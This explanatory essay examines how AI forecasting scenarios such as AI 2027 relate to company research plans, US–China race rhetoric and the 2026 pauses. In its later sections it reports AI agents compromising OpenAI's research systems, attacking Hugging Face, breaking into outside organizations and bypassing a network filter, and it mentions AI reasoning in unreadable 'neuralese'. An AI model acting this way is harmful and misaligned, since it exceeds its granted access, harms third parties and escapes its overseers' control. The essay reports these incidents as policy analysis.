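Even a clear change in priorities would be hard to attribute to a scenario, because the new models that make a scenario look plausible can also be a direct reason for the change. A funder who moved money to security in 2026 might have done so because of AI 2027, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking, or both. Funders could provide better evidence by publishing their estimates for each scenario before and after reading one, along with the grants they changed as a result.

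## How the scenarios bear on capability research

AI companies, like safety funders, have to choose projects before they know which scenario is right. Their choices also affect which scenario happens, because a company that trains AI to do research makes it more likely that AI will soon do so.

### What each scenario gives developers reason to build

If AI 2027 is right, a developer should build coding agents first and automated researchers next. It should keep as many chips as it can for experiments, because it will soon have far more AI workers than chips for them to use. Research taste then becomes the most valuable skill to train. Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply that Kokotajlo and colleagues endorsed, guessed that the best researchers at AI companies get about ten times as much out of the same chips as the median employee. He thought much better taste and flawless engineering could make experiments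 more than 100 times as useful. A company that accepted these estimates would gain more from training research taste than from buying ten times as many chips.

Products matter less in this scenario. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander expects companies to release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use the resources to speed up their research. The policy analyst Anton Leicht objected that investors and governments will keep supporting enormous spending on AI only if it succeeds in real use, and that serving customers takes chips away from research. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that private demonstrations would keep investors interested for the year or so that the explosion takes. They pointed out that investors had valued Safe Superintelligence, a company with no products, at $30 billion. This answer is reasonable for a one-year takeoff, but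 a company facing a five-year takeoff would probably need customers.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is the slow part, reliability is worth more than extra intelligence. Suppose AI does a job that takes a person an hour, checking the result takes ten minutes, and the person redoes any failure by hand. With an 80% success rate, each job takes an average of 22 minutes of human time. A 95% success rate cuts this to 13 minutes, ten of which are spent checking. To save those ten minutes, a developer has to make the AI reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work.

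The host of AI Explained, a YouTube channel, made a similar criticism of AI 2027. He thought 80% reliability was far too low for work that requires 99%. He also expected specialist companies to ration their proprietary data, which would leave odd gaps in otherwise excellent AI. A developer that agrees should negotiate for that data and fit its products into the software that hospitals or law firms already use.

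New learning methods matter most if progress with current ones stalls. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, doesn't believe language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about how the physical world behaves, and that a model trained to predict words doesn't learn to predict the consequences of its actions, as it would need to do in order to plan. He wants developers to build "world models", which learn largely from video and predict what will happen next without trying to reproduce every detail.

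Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is less pessimistic about language models but thinks good agents will take about a decade. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents don't remember what people teach them on the job. He also considers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, very wasteful. If an attempt ends in the right answer, the training rewards every step, including the wrong turns. His reasons support work on memory and more precise feedback. Coding agents improved rapidly in 2026, so present methods hadn't stalled by then, but this doesn't fully rebut either man's view, because most work lacks the automatic tests that coding has.

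*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published for Anthropic in June 2026, considers a similar stall, in which progress levels off until somebody replaces the transformer design. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has stopped improving. It also mentions shortages of chips and electricity, which would favour models that need less computation.

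| What the scenario assumes | What a developer has most reason to build | Main use of chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI soon automates its own research | Coding agents, then automated researchers | Experiments |
| Society takes decades to adopt AI | Reliable products that fit into existing work | Serving customers |
| Present methods stall | New ways of learning | Many small trials of new ideas |
| Chips or electricity run short | Models that need less computation | The most valuable tasks only |
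| People lose influence without a takeover | AI that can replace managers, because competing companies will buy it | Serving customers |

Coding agents are a good investment in almost every scenario. They earn money now, and they help with whatever research a company prefers, including a search for new designs. Building them is therefore weak evidence of which scenario a company believes, and a stated date for building an automated researcher is better evidence.

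### OpenAI's targets and Anthropic's three futures

On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI set dates for building AI that can do research. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that by March 2026 this goal had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. OpenAI was combining its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) to build what Pachocki called "a whole research lab in a data center".

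On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

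"Intern" seems a fair description, though OpenAI chose the definition and judged the result itself. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Building a system by March 2028 that decides what to research would require a different kind of progress from running more agents.

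Anthropic's account doesn't set a date. Besides the stall, it describes a future in which AI does most of the work while people choose the direction and judge the results, and another in which AI designs its own successors without people. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the one in which people still choose the direction.

Judgement is the main gap in Anthropic's data too. The company collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are therefore getting better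 at avoiding the researchers' mistakes, but this doesn't show that they have better judgement overall.

Anthropic replies that great insights in AI come years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a company could go much faster without AI that has excellent taste, by finding and automating each step that slows it down. When AI began writing most of its code, Anthropic found that people couldn't review it fast enough, so it built an AI reviewer. It estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The weakness in the argument is that companies may not be able to automate choosing what to investigate.

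### Did AI 2027 shape these plans?

OpenAI announced its two deadlines six months after AI 2027 appeared, so the story could have influenced them. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that a team member gave a talk at OpenAI in the first weeks after publication. But OpenAI was already aiming to automate research in July 2023, when it announced a team whose goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The Information also describes automated research as a long-held ambition of companies like OpenAI.

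Capability research also influenced the scenarios. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and knew what its researchers hoped to build. AI 2027 gave its fictional company a strategy that real companies already found attractive.

The dates don't match well either. AI 2027 places a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027, seven months before OpenAI's target of March 2028. By December 2025, Kokotajlo didn't expect even an automated coder until late 2029. If OpenAI had taken its schedule from the forecasters, it would probably have chosen a later date. AI 2027 seems to have described plans that companies already had. It may still have made some employees feel more urgency, but nobody has published evidence of that.

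Anthropic's essay is closer to AI 2027 in content, since both describe AI that builds its successors and may pass its faults on to them. But the essay came out 14 months later, and Favaro and Clark base their argument on METR's time horizons and Anthropic's own records. By then, a company could have the same worries from looking at its own data.

### Does a story about a race make a race likelier?

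Some critics think AI 2027 helps bring about the competition it warns against. Soon after it appeared, Saffron Huang wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes "accurately" is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She discusses this criticism in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She objected that the authors' credentials and very specific narrative give people new to AI a false impression of the near future. If readers see that future as settled, they may stop trying to choose a different one.

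Suppose each of two governments will race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. If both put that chance at 40%, neither races. A persuasive scenario that raises both estimates to 60% makes both race, and each then takes the other's behaviour as proof that the scenario was right.

This worry predates AI 2027. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both a real race and talk of one could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

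The plot of AI 2027 strengthens the objection, because China's theft of an American model's weights is the main argument for continuing to race, and the only AI that turns out to be aligned is American. A reader could easily conclude that beating China and keeping AI safe are the same goal, although AI 2027 doesn't say so.

They reply in a footnote to the scenario that they aren't trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope that what they describe won't happen. Their intentions don't determine the story's effect, but its plot offers a better defence. In the race ending, both countries race and nearly everyone in both dies. The story may make a government think its rival is more likely to race, but it also gives that government a reason not to want to win by racing.

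The writers also hoped AI 2027 would help prevent some of the events it describes. In one ending, AI systems stop reasoning in English and switch to "neuralese", internal signals that carry more information but that people can't read. Alexander hopes that researchers deciding whether to build this will remember that it doomed humanity in AI 2027. He also writes that if both governments see a dangerous race coming, they might make a deal beforehand. The group later wrote Plan A to work out what such a deal could look like.

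### What officials took from it

American leaders were already committed to a race before AI 2027 came out. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* recalls that one of President Trump's first acts in 2025 was an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard". Fortune's (2025) report on that summit called the contest with China an arms race. AI 2027 therefore can't have started the race. It could have strengthened the belief in one, but a government that already puts the chance of a race at 90% won't change course because a story raises it to 95%.

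Vance is the clearest case of a senior official who read the scenario. On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo. Douthat interviewed Vance days later. In the transcript of that interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said he hadn't listened to the Kokotajlo episode but had read Kokotajlo's "paper".

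Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. He hoped Pope Leo would provide moral leadership on AI, because he didn't think the American government was equipped to do so.

Vance's answer doesn't show whether AI 2027 influenced him, since nobody knows how he would have answered before reading it. People have read the answer both as a failure of AI 2027, because he thought first of China, and as a success, because he didn't dismiss a pause. His other answers suggest limited influence. He expected AI to make truck drivers more productive rather than replace them, and worried most about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. He did fear that no bank account would be secure, but people had been warning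 about AI and hacking long before AI 2027.

Whether there is a race to win depends on the scenario. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, described several possible worlds in an interview with PBS. In one, AI that improves itself gives the first country to build it an advantage that others would struggle to overcome. He said the heads of major American AI companies were among those who thought we live in that world. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. A country that came second in that contest would have time to catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The New York Times that it's hard to call it a race, because the two countries want very different things from AI.

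AI 2027 also reached a large audience outside government. Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website within weeks, and they gave talks at OpenAI, Harvard and the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland told AXRP that some people had entered AI safety because of the scenario and probably had a clearer picture of the danger than they would have otherwise, but he gave no numbers. Officials and company staff encountered the scenario, but there is no evidence in the record that any of them changed a research plan because of it.

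### Pauses and calls to slow down

By mid-2026 AI companies themselves were discussing a slowdown. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, overstated this position, reporting that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's offer commits it to little for now, because nobody can yet check whether a distant rival has stopped training. But Anthropic has a serious reason for the condition, since a company that stopped alone would mostly just change who was in front.

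Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own concerns about self-improving AI in December 2025. So both companies were aiming to automate research while warning about where it might lead.

In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for something between racing and stopping. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that most signatories wanted to prevent an extremely fast jump in capability and didn't oppose AI progress itself. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

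The companies' actual pauses followed incidents. OpenAI shut down the service it used to train models on 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems, then brought it back with tighter restrictions. It had also found that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested and strengthened its defences. Some other training resumed sooner.

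OpenAI's figures suggest that a narrow restriction may do little to slow research. On 7 August the company tightened the rules for Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that models of Astra's class had been using about a quarter of the chips in this kind of training, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Research on less capable models is probably less dangerous, so the restriction may still have reduced the risk. But anyone who wants to slow AI research as a whole also has to decide how companies may use the chips that a restriction frees up.

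Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after disclosing in July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. It halted outside hacking evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools, because an agent in training had bypassed a network filter.

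In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate how fast they advance, and he asked governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. METR's November report on Anthropic is an example of what such access can produce. The acceleration METR found also suggests that the summer's pauses hadn't slowed Anthropic much.

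The American government refused to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, days after saying that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes". On the same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

The incidents clearly caused the pauses, so AI 2027 isn't needed to explain them. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August, also treats the Hugging Face hack as the turning point for researchers, who had been optimistic only months before. The calls to slow down are harder to attribute. Anthropic made its offer in June, before the hack, and based it on its own measurements. "Pacing the Frontier" warned against the kind of sudden acceleration that AI 2027 describes, but by then the companies were publishing similar warnings themselves. At most,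 AI 2027 had made people familiar with the danger before the evidence arrived.

The cause of a pause affects how long it lasts. A company that stops because an agent escaped can start again once it has fixed the flaw that let it out, as OpenAI did in August. A pause based on a forecast has to begin before anything has gone wrong, so companies and governments need to agree in advance on what would trigger it. Anthropic adds that they need to agree on what would end the pause and who would decide.
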